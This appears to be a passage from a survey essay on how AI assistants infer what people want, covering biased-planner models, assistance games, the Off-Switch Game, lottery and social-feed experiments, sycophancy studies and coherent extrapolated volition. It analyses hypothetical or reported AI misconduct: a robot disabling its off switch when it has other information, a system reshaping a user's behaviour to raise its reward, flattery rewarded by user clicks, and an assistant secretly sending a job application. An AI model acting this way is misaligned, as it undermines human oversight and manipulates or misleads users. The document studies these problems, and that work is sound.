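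When Shah and colleagues tested an agent that really was rational, learning the planner earned about 86–87% of the possible reward, while an exact model earned 98%. They concluded that the neural network's imprecision lost more reward than learning the biases gained. But the exact model earned under 9% when the agent chose noisily. All of these agents were programs, and no one knows whether people keep the same biases from one task to the next, as the method requires.

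If the system knows someone's bias, the bias can even help it infer what she wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person who could walk past a dangerous hole to reach one of several rewards. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are, so her behaviour doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for her favourite. If the system knew Ines was an optimist, her hopeless application to a famous firm in Lisbon would be good evidence of where she would like to work. If it didn't know her bias, the same application could mean several things.

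So a designer can get useful inferences by building in a few assumptions, such as that people mostly say what they mean and are at least moderately good at getting what they want. Hardly anyone would object to those, but the assumption about fear in Ines's case is more contestable, and it moved the estimate from 40% to 63%. Whoever sets the figure for how much fear delays people therefore partly determines what the algorithm infers Ines wants.

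### Assistance games and the off switch

In the methods so far, the person supplies evidence and the machine draws conclusions. In an assistance game, both are players with the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine sees what she does, takes actions of its own, and scores well only if things turn out well by her standards. Researchers introduced the idea in 2014 and again in 2016, the second time under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

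This can give the assistant reason to ask a question or wait until it knows more, and the human reason to make her wishes obvious, for instance by doing the most revealing part of a job first. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the assistant also has less reason to deceive her, because its score depends on her real goal rather than her approval.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to study whether a robot would let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the human. It can act without giving her a say, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

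Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and she chooses correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. This is the same as Ines's case, except that the interruption doesn't reduce the value of waiting.

In general, the robot's reason to wait is

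Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead when the action is worth U to her, and E means the average over what the robot thinks U might be. The first term is the value of leaving the decision to her, and the second is the best the robot can do alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if she always decides correctly, Δ is never negative. If the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her, Δ is above zero. The robot then leaves its off switch alone because her use of the switch is information it needs.

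The result changes once she can make mistakes. A robot that is certain of what she wants has no use for her decision, and will wait only if it believes she never gets it wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes as it should be. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red button. For a human who is noisily rational, or makes some other kind of mistake, they derive

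Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here μ is the robot's estimate of U, and σ² is the variance of its belief, or how unsure it is. The paper assumes this belief follows a bell curve. E[π′] measures how strongly her willingness to let the robot proceed increases with the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is unsure and her decisions track what is good for her, and less when it is confident and she might overrule it by mistake.

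Later analyses agree that the robot's uncertainty is important. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows she is irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be sufficient. A designer also can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what anyone wants is useless.

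All of this depends on the robot having roughly the right model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann cite later work showing that a wrong model can lead to disastrous decisions with high confidence. In Ines's case, for example, suppose the assistant puts the chance that she wants the job at 63%, and wrongly believes that fear makes her answers right only 60% of the time. It then calculates that asking is worth about 1.3 and sending about 2.5, so it sends the form, although she would have given a good answer.

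It could also go wrong by leaving out a possibility. Perhaps it has considered only that Ines wants the job in Lisbon and is lazy, or that she wants it and is scared, and not that she enjoys praying for Lisbon more than she would enjoy living there. Because she wants the job under both explanations it has considered, it is certain that she does and has no reason to ask.

An assistant may also have other sources of information, as Ines's assistant does because it can read her mail. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself.

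Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse possibility. If a person isn't fully rational, a machine that maximises her reward can increase it by changing how she acts. Advertisers already do something like this when they talk people into buying a product and then treat the sales as proof that people like it. An assistant designed to get Ines what she really wants might conclude that her own behaviour is in the way and try to change it.

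### Larger games

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in a version of the video game Minecraft, where an assistant that hasn't seen the plan helps a player build a house. The house is made of blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid, and they estimate that there are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

A standard learning method mostly taught the assistant to do nothing. The assistant had to learn to guess the house and help build it at the same time, and early in training nearly every block it placed was wrong. The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates the two jobs. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and the program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. Working with a simulated player, the assistant built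 about 27% of the house, and the player needed 158 actions instead of 200. It also learned from corrections: when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the other extra blocks. Real players also found it more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared training with assistance games only to the earlier stages of the usual training, not to full RLHF, because a rater can't easily judge one small move, such as a step to the left. Their results therefore don't show that assistance games beat the method behind today's chatbots. The researchers suggest that developers could train chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it.

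To train the assistant, the researchers first needed a simulated player that behaved like a person. They tested the assumption that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose roughly what is best for them. Even in a game about stacking blocks, this assumption described people poorly. Simulated players based on it finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The simulated players were also bad at predicting what people would do next. Players trained on recordings of five people did much better, and the best combined imitation with planning ahead.

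In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a version in which the two players meet repeatedly and what the human wants can differ each time. Learning is difficult because the two could coordinate in so many ways. With just ten possible wants, ten signals the human could give and ten responses, there are 10²⁰ pairs of strategies. They give what they describe as the first learning algorithms for this setting that provably work in a reasonable time. The players eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a conjecture that most computer scientists believe is false.

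The learning can be slow. In the basic version, halving the guaranteed shortfall per round takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a kind of code beforehand, four times as many are enough.

The guarantee holds only if the human also follows the algorithm designed for her, and Ines isn't following one. The assistant in the game also learns after every round how well it did, whereas Ines's assistant might not learn for years whether Lisbon was a good idea. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's wants change over time, but not in response to the assistant's actions. They prove that if wants can respond to those actions, there are fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn. Ines's wants might well respond, since after a year of help with applications she could come to want a new job every spring.

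## Experiments in which words, choices and approval disagree

The numbers in the calculation for Ines were invented, but researchers have tested how well a program serves people when it learns from their words, their choices, or their approval of what it has done. The results depend a good deal on how each team defined success.

### Thirteen lotteries and a set of instructions

Ellis and Huang compared people's words and choices directly. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026. They excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless (one wrote only "select A"), which left 267. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI how to choose lotteries for them. They could look at their earlier choices while writing. Later they made their own choices in 13 new but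 similar pairs. Their bonus could depend on a lottery the AI had picked, which gave them a reason to write useful instructions.

Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then tried to predict the new choices from different information.

| What the predictor had | Share of the new choices it got right |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote after seeing her 13 choices | 73% |
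| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, with a standard economic model in place of the AI | 75% |

The gap between 71% and 74% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Choices also took little effort to collect. On average, two of the harder choices did as well as a person's entire written instructions.

Ellis and Huang think people simply had trouble putting their preferences into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546 and came close to matching the choices themselves. (When GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions, they worked no better than people's own, so it matters which AI does the writing.)

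Some preferences are harder to describe than others. Suppose a man prefers a certain $20 to an 80% chance of $30, but prefers a 20% chance of $30 to a 25% chance of $20. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so the usual theory of rational choice says he should pick the same amount both times, but many people don't. Among people who showed no reversals of this kind, predictions from instructions and from choices were about equally accurate. Each reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of predictions from instructions, but only 2.6 points for predictions from choices. The man can describe the pattern in instructions only if he has noticed it, but his choices contain it either way.

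Results also varied widely between people. Choices gave better predictions for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. Participants had to say which of the two AIs should act for them, and most picked the one they expected to do better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that was better, a result Ellis and Huang could not distinguish from chance. If the assistant asked Ines whether to go by what she says or what she does, it would learn which one she allows, but that one might not be the better guide.

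Developers may be deciding for the user whether a model follows her instructions or her past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from how the two companies train their models, though they didn't test that.

All these scores measure agreement with choices the same person made a little later, in the same kind of task. An AI scored well by copying her carelessness if she was careless in both rounds, and it lost a point by obeying her if she wrote "never gamble when you can have a sure thing", meant it, and then gambled. The experiment therefore can't show whether words or choices better capture what people would want after thinking it over. Ellis and Huang accept that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and choices differ because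 of impatience or a wish to look good, though their lotteries offered little temptation of that kind.

### Why more engagement can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before noticing. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping she will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been grateful for the refill.

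They turn this into a model of someone looking at a feed of posts or videos. She has a reflective side, which knows what it wants from the visit, and an impulsive side, which just reacts to the item in front of it. (They call these "system 2" and "system 1".) While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and it costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, the interest continues with probability q. Once it has gone, she would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of drawing her on to one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. On average,

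benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In both lines, the first term covers the part of the visit she wanted and the second the part she would rather have skipped. She knows her own weakness, so she stays away if the benefit would be negative. The table shows some cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| The feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
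| Nothing moreish in it | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her real interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these feeds keep her for ten items each, but one gives her a benefit of 10 and the other gives her none. A company that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only the moreishness, engagement is highest at exactly the setting where she gets no benefit. If the platform makes the feed any more moreish, she suddenly quits, even though her long visits might have suggested that she was happy.

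Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because tempting content is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that in the same example v rises by 0.8 for each unit of p. Her benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls after that, and it is still zero when engagement is at its maximum.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers what they want from their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in built by a well-meaning outsider would make the same mistake if it had the same data. Ines's assistant would also make this mistake if it saw her watching videos of Lisbon flats until midnight and lined up more of them for the next evening.

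Because this is a model, it shows what could happen, not how often it does. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the person's actual ones, whereas Bernheim and Rangel declined to say whether Ines's calm choice on Wednesday or her swim on Saturday showed what she wanted. The assumption is reasonable for potato chips, but the model doesn't establish it. It could be wrong for a man who keeps planning to watch documentaries but watches comedies, since he may just like comedies more.

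### What people say about their own feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of 806 American users in February 2023. The site's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to respond to them, for example by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then read both sets, mixed in random order, and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

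Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a newest-first feed, so by their behaviour they preferred it. When asked, users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, a very small difference. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and the algorithm's selection left readers feeling somewhat worse about the other political side.

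Milli and colleagues then made a third feed for each user from the ten tweets she had said she most wanted. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked her own. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. These answers suggest that many people are content to see their opponents abused, even if they may regret the time they spend on angry politics.

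Each user had only about twenty tweets to pick from, and the algorithm had supplied half of them, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, attacks became much rarer, and the feed didn't narrow to the user's own side. This never overruled users, because it only decided between tweets they had rated the same. But the preference for civility came from the researchers, who had to choose some rule for breaking ties.

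The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study measured them at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the feed changed anyone for long. An experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that changing how posts were ranked for up to three months had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied a question similar to that of the Twitter experiment, on the same site, now called X. In autumn 2024 they recorded the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the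 values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts, so on average the algorithm favoured what people said mattered less to them.

Part of the explanation may be that people use likes, reposts and replies differently. They tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, but their replies followed their values much less closely, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that went against theirs. People also reply to argue with posts they dislike. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so a user who argues with a post may be shown more posts like it. Similarly, an assistant that took Ines's irritated replies to recruiters as a sign of interest would find her more recruiters.

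That explanation is still tentative. The study recorded only 961 actions that 149 people took on posts, and it didn't test whether replying changes the feed. When Epstein and colleagues ran the study again, the mismatch held for Democrats, but Republicans' values had a very slight positive correlation with what the algorithm promoted.

If clicks mislead, a recommender could aim at what people would like to want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tried this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. People answered the second question according to their own hopes for themselves, without being given extra information or time to reflect. The researchers used these answers to train one program to predict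 actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones.

The main experiment had 6,488 participants, who indicated which of 42 articles they felt inclined to read now or save for later. Most then got a recommendation from one of the two programs, while a comparison group got a random article. For 2,504 people, the two programs would have recommended different articles. For instance, the program aiming at ideals was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal. The ratings below are on a seven-point scale.

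| | Recommended by actual preference | Recommended by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it over a random article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay about a fifth more per month for the service that aimed at their ideals, though people tend to overstate what they will pay.

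Khambatta and colleagues conclude that such a system makes users better off, but their results can't establish that. Most of the measures that favoured ideals were based on what people said right after reading one article. Someone who thinks she ought to read about pensions may also think she ought to feel better afterwards. The lottery experiment had the opposite weakness, because it scored everything by later choices. It would help to know whether anyone in the finance group saved more money that year.

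Still, the result makes it harder to treat clicks as a full measure of what people want. It also shows that what people do can indicate their ideals, since the program used what each new person wanted to read now and what she wanted to save to predict what she would ideally read. Ines has in effect saved the Lisbon form for later by keeping it in her drafts for three weeks.

### Approval as evidence

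Approval is a person's judgment of something she has already received, such as a chatbot user's thumbs-up on an answer. Developers value these clicks because the user is judging help with her own problem, whereas the paid raters in RLHF judge help with other people's. But clicking takes almost no effort, and she usually does it before she has found out how the advice turns out.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained that it had made several changes at once, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that it believed the changes together had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off,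 but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it. User approval may therefore have misled the company both in training the model and in deciding to release it. Because the changes were made together, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the flattery the clicks caused.

Flattery can also affect how people treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people consulted either a sycophantic AI or a less flattering one about a conflict with someone else. Those who got the flattering advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. In two studies they also trusted the AI more, rated its answers higher and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering answers mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain why people were less willing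 to repair the conflict, since it is easier to stay angry with someone whose side never comes up.

Cheng and colleagues argue that anyone can be susceptible to this, not only vulnerable or naive users. But they measured what people said they were willing to do, which may differ from what they would actually do. Some participants may also have had nothing to apologise for. The ratings are still a poor guide, because an AI that takes everybody's side will please the people in the wrong just as much.

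Anthropic has looked for similar patterns in ordinary use. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations with people from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might disempower someone by giving her false beliefs, replacing her moral judgement with the AI's, or leading her to act against her own values. They mostly measured the potential for these harms, because a transcript seldom shows what the person really values or what she did next.

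Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and under 1% of those on software. In some severe cases, the AI told users that they really were prophets or divine beings, with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete scripts for love letters and job applications, which users seem to have sent unchanged.

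Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had made a moral judgement or taken an action against their own values. Some users who had sent messages the AI wrote for them came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

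The low ratings in those last cases are partly a result of the method, since the researchers looked for expressions of regret when identifying such cases. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative. People can't mark down an error they haven't noticed, and someone wrongly told that she is a prophet may be delighted.

The findings also call for caution because only some users rate conversations, and a rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have been thanking the AI for something harmless. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier was within one step of human judges over 95% of the time, but on a four-step scale that leaves considerable room for error. People who hand over a decision also aren't always harmed by it. Sharma and colleagues compare the AI to a doctor, whose patients depend on her judgement but aren't worse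 off if she acts in what they consider their best interest.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether preference models, the reward functions used in RLHF, had picked up the ratings' bias. With Claude's help, they wrote 360 test conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, then generated 32 replies to each. One of Anthropic's preference models picked the best reply in each set. It chose disempowering replies about as often as they came up, so it didn't reproduce the users' apparent preference for them, but it didn't filter them out either. The program that judged the replies was inconsistent, and sometimes passed one version of the same advice only because it ended with something like "but you know best".

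Suppose Ines asks her assistant whether God is telling her to move to Lisbon. She might well give a thumbs-up to "Yes, definitely", although the assistant can't know that. If it asked what makes her think so instead, she might not give one, even if the question helped her more.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training assistants on how people fare over a longer period, and having them check in with users occasionally. Ines could give a better-informed verdict after six months in Lisbon than on the night the form was sent. But training on later verdicts can also reinforce bad behavior. If the assistant had sent the form in secret and she got the job and loved it, she might forgive it and click thumbs-up, and a system trained on that click would learn to send the next form without asking.

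## Informed and idealised preferences

A person's idealised preference is what she would prefer if she were better informed or had thought for longer. For example, an assistant could try to predict the verdict Ines would give after six months in Lisbon, and act on it today.

### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him, since he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and the choice of box B his "volition".

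Even in this easy case, knowing what Fred wants doesn't settle what to do. Most people would just tell him where the diamond is, but Yudkowsky also mentions letting him look inside, handing him box B, quietly moving the diamond to box A, destroying box A with a flamethrower, and letting him get it wrong so that he chooses more carefully next time.

When Fred learns where the diamond is, he changes his plan but keeps his aim. Some moral disputes may also be about how to achieve a shared aim. In Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), two parties on an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but the Dexters think driving on the right prevents them and the Sinisters think driving on the left does. An AI in charge of traffic could serve both by finding out which side is safer. But Yudkowsky concedes that people who lived there would call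 it a moral question and choose sides partly by party loyalty. A Sinister who has seen the accident figures might still want to drive on the left because his grandparents did. He then wants something besides safety, and the figures can't show that he is wrong to want it.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper goes much further. In its example, Fred decides to murder Steve and explains that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. A machine that can look inside Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and has made up the reason. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The machine works out that with less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

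This time the machine has removed one of Fred's motives because another part of him disapproves of it. That is easy to accept when the motive is murderous. But suppose Ines learned as a child that ambition is a sin, and wants the Lisbon job largely out of ambition. By the same reasoning, the assistant could remove the ambition, conclude that she doesn't really want the job, and delete the form. Somebody has to choose between her conscience and her ambition, and learning more about Lisbon won't help them do it.

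### What people would want if they knew

Philosophers had worked on this idea long before anyone applied it to AI. On an informed-desire account, something is good for a person because she would want it if she understood what it was like. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) gives cases that make this account attractive. A thirsty man stops wanting a glass of water when he learns that it is poisoned. Someone who wants to see a man hanged changes his mind when he learns that the man is the defence lawyer.

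In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick asked what a person would desire if she had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. In 1979 Richard Brandt counted only the desires that would survive if she repeatedly and vividly considered the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. This wording avoids an awkward result, because a fully informed Ines would have no use for a guidebook to Lisbon but could still see that the actual Ines needs one.

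These accounts cover more than mistakes about means. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that you may have no desire for pineapple now but love it once you taste it. One could say you wanted something delicious all along and pineapple is a means to it. Donald Hubin, whom Sobel discusses, would handle such cases by relying on the desires people already have for things in themselves. But some experiences seem to give people new aims. A man who spends a month nursing a stranger may come to care about strangers in general, and it would be a stretch to say he had always wanted to.

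### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky asked what a machine far more intelligent than people should do on everyone's behalf. He proposed that it start by working out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want under certain conditions, to the extent that their wishes would agree.

| Condition | What it changes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Beliefs about facts | Fred asks for box B |
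| Thought faster | Time and ability to think | Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana sees that three ropes and a teddy bear will do |
| Were more the people we wished we were | Traits and motives that people would change in themselves | Fred gives up his plan to kill Steve |
| Had grown up farther together | The influence people have on one another | Nobody's future self develops alone in a padded cell |
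| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | Which desires count | Fred would have a say in whether his hatred counts |
| Interpreted as we wish that interpreted | The procedure itself | The machine may rewrite its method, or drop it |

The prediction won't always be clear. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and "muddle" for how far they contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain those wishes to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she couldn't understand them at all.

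When people disagree, CEV doesn't simply count heads. A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It also takes more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one. Suppose our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons no one today could follow. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. If the predictions become too chaotic, the machine shouldn't guess. It should call a programmer or shut itself down. (Later in the same paper he has second thoughts about building these voting rules into the first version, because a rule that demands compromise is hard to get rid of by compromise.)

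Yudkowsky didn't intend people to treat each other this way, because he thinks we predict each other too badly, and enjoy interfering too much, to extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Yudkowsky makes an exception for powers like a genie's, since he doesn't think it would help Fred to give him a genie that warned him about a deadly wish and then granted it. An assistant that can send a job application has power much closer to a friend's than to a genie's.

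### Can an idealised self stand in for the real one?

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices that would turn us into different people, such as the choice between a secular and a religious life. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, sets out Rosati's two objections to letting an "Ideal Advisor", the fully informed version of a person, decide what is good for that person.

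First, she may not care what the advisor wants. For example, a woman may freely tell her friends their faults. Her advisor has to feel for the friends to grasp how much this hurts them. If the woman has no such feeling, she may care as little about the advisor's wishes as someone who hates chocolate cares about a chocolate lover's advice.

Rosati also doubts that there could be such an advisor. Comparing two flavours of ice cream is easy because tasting one doesn't change who you are. But to appreciate both a life of close attention to others and a life of stubborn insensitivity, the advisor would have to become each kind of person in turn. Someone who could change that much might have no settled character on which to base a preference for either life.

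Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, had already called the whole approach unworkable. For example, an advisor who has experienced one possible first kiss can no longer experience another as a first. The same difficulty affects Rosati's religious choice, since someone who has lost her faith can't find out what it is like never to have doubted. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general point that the limitations such accounts remove play a fundamental part in shaping our capacity to value things.

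Norlin replies that these arguments work only against accounts that require full information. An account based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing would avoid them, and he thinks Rosati might accept it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers another of Rosati's objections, that the theory ties people to their current motives even though their ideals may conflict with them. He suggests counting the ideals among the motives.

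Norlin's more modest version is enough for most of what an assistant does. The assistant can tell Ines what flats cost in Lisbon and how many hours the job involves, and knowing this will improve her preference. But Norlin's version can't determine whether she would be better off as the woman she would become in Lisbon or the one she would become at home.

In "Why Idealize?" (2005) the philosopher David Enoch asks the more basic question of why a person's wants should be corrected at all. If your watch may be wrong, it makes sense to change the battery, because there is a correct time that doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were simply whatever your watch showed, a new battery would make it no more accurate. Informed-desire theorists hold that Lisbon is good for Ines because she wants it. If they correct her wants first because her uncorrected wants might miss what is good for her,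 then something besides her wants already makes it good.

Sobel, who by 2009 thought informed-desire accounts the most plausible on offer, replied that there are facts to get right, but they are about what the options are like. Someone testing which ice cream you like best will have you cleanse your palate between flavours, and he can see why toothpaste would spoil the test without knowing beforehand which flavour you'll prefer. Similarly, if Ines wants a Lisbon that exists only in her imagination, her desire isn't really for Lisbon. Enoch also thought that correcting people's desires breaks the theory's connection to the actual person. Sobel answers that we happily ask locals where to eat, and don't feel that the resulting desires belong to someone else. Enoch wasn't convinced, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

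Sobel's answer is persuasive, but it justifies only giving people an accurate picture of their options. It doesn't justify making Ines kinder, cleverer or less ambitious before asking what she wants. CEV also makes some changes of that kind, and Yudkowsky has to defend them separately, by arguing that people themselves wish to be better.

### Too many idealised selves, or none

The same person could also improve in different directions. If Ines spent a year reading economists and then a year reading mystics, she might reach different conclusions than if she had read the mystics first, though either way she would know more than she does now. According to the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, this worried the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He argued that because most people are inconsistent, each could develop in many ways, and someone would have to choose which version to follow.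 He proposed combining people's current goals and beliefs instead, but a system that accepts everyone's current beliefs might well give Fred box A.

Carlsmith (2021) concludes in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't always try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and have to create themselves, often here and now. If he is right, Ines's decision about Lisbon will partly make her the person whose preferences the assistant is trying to predict, so if the assistant decided for her, it would be choosing between her possible selves.

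Yudkowsky would count much of this as spread, and his machine is supposed to leave people's options open when spread is high. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thinks there would be so much spread that no single volition would emerge. If the machine then shut itself down, as Yudkowsky wanted, it would not stop other people from building AI by other methods. Hibbard also finds Yudkowsky inconsistent. Yudkowsky ridicules the idea of training an AI on human smiles, because it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, yet he expects his own system to recognise human screams.

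Hibbard also objects that CEV works out a "final" volition in advance, when history has no final state. This is partly unfair, since Yudkowsky describes CEV as a way of asking what solution people want, and people could then replace that solution. But Hibbard wanted the AI to keep interacting with people, which matters for Ines because she can correct an assistant that asks her again next month, but not a forecast of herself at sixty that she never sees.

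Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden doubt that people have true preferences to recover beneath their mistakes. They say that economists who try to strip away those mistakes imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, kept from getting what he wants by faulty psychology. A man might pick cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the counter, and fruit when fruit is at the front, even though he knows how both taste and what both do to his waistline. More information and better logic needn't give him a fixed ranking, because it isn't illogical to feel hungrier for the cake you can see.

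A defender can reply that extrapolation doesn't need a complete inner ranking. Fred has a definite answer about the diamond even if he has none about cake. A system could act on the first and leave the second open, much as Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves options unranked when a person's choices conflict. The reply works, but it means the method helps least with the decisions people find hardest.

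Other preferences look suspect even though they are steady and well informed. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although the widows were probably no healthier. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone has shaped it to fit what she can get. If Ines thinks she has no chance of the job, she may be telling herself that Lisbon is too hot.

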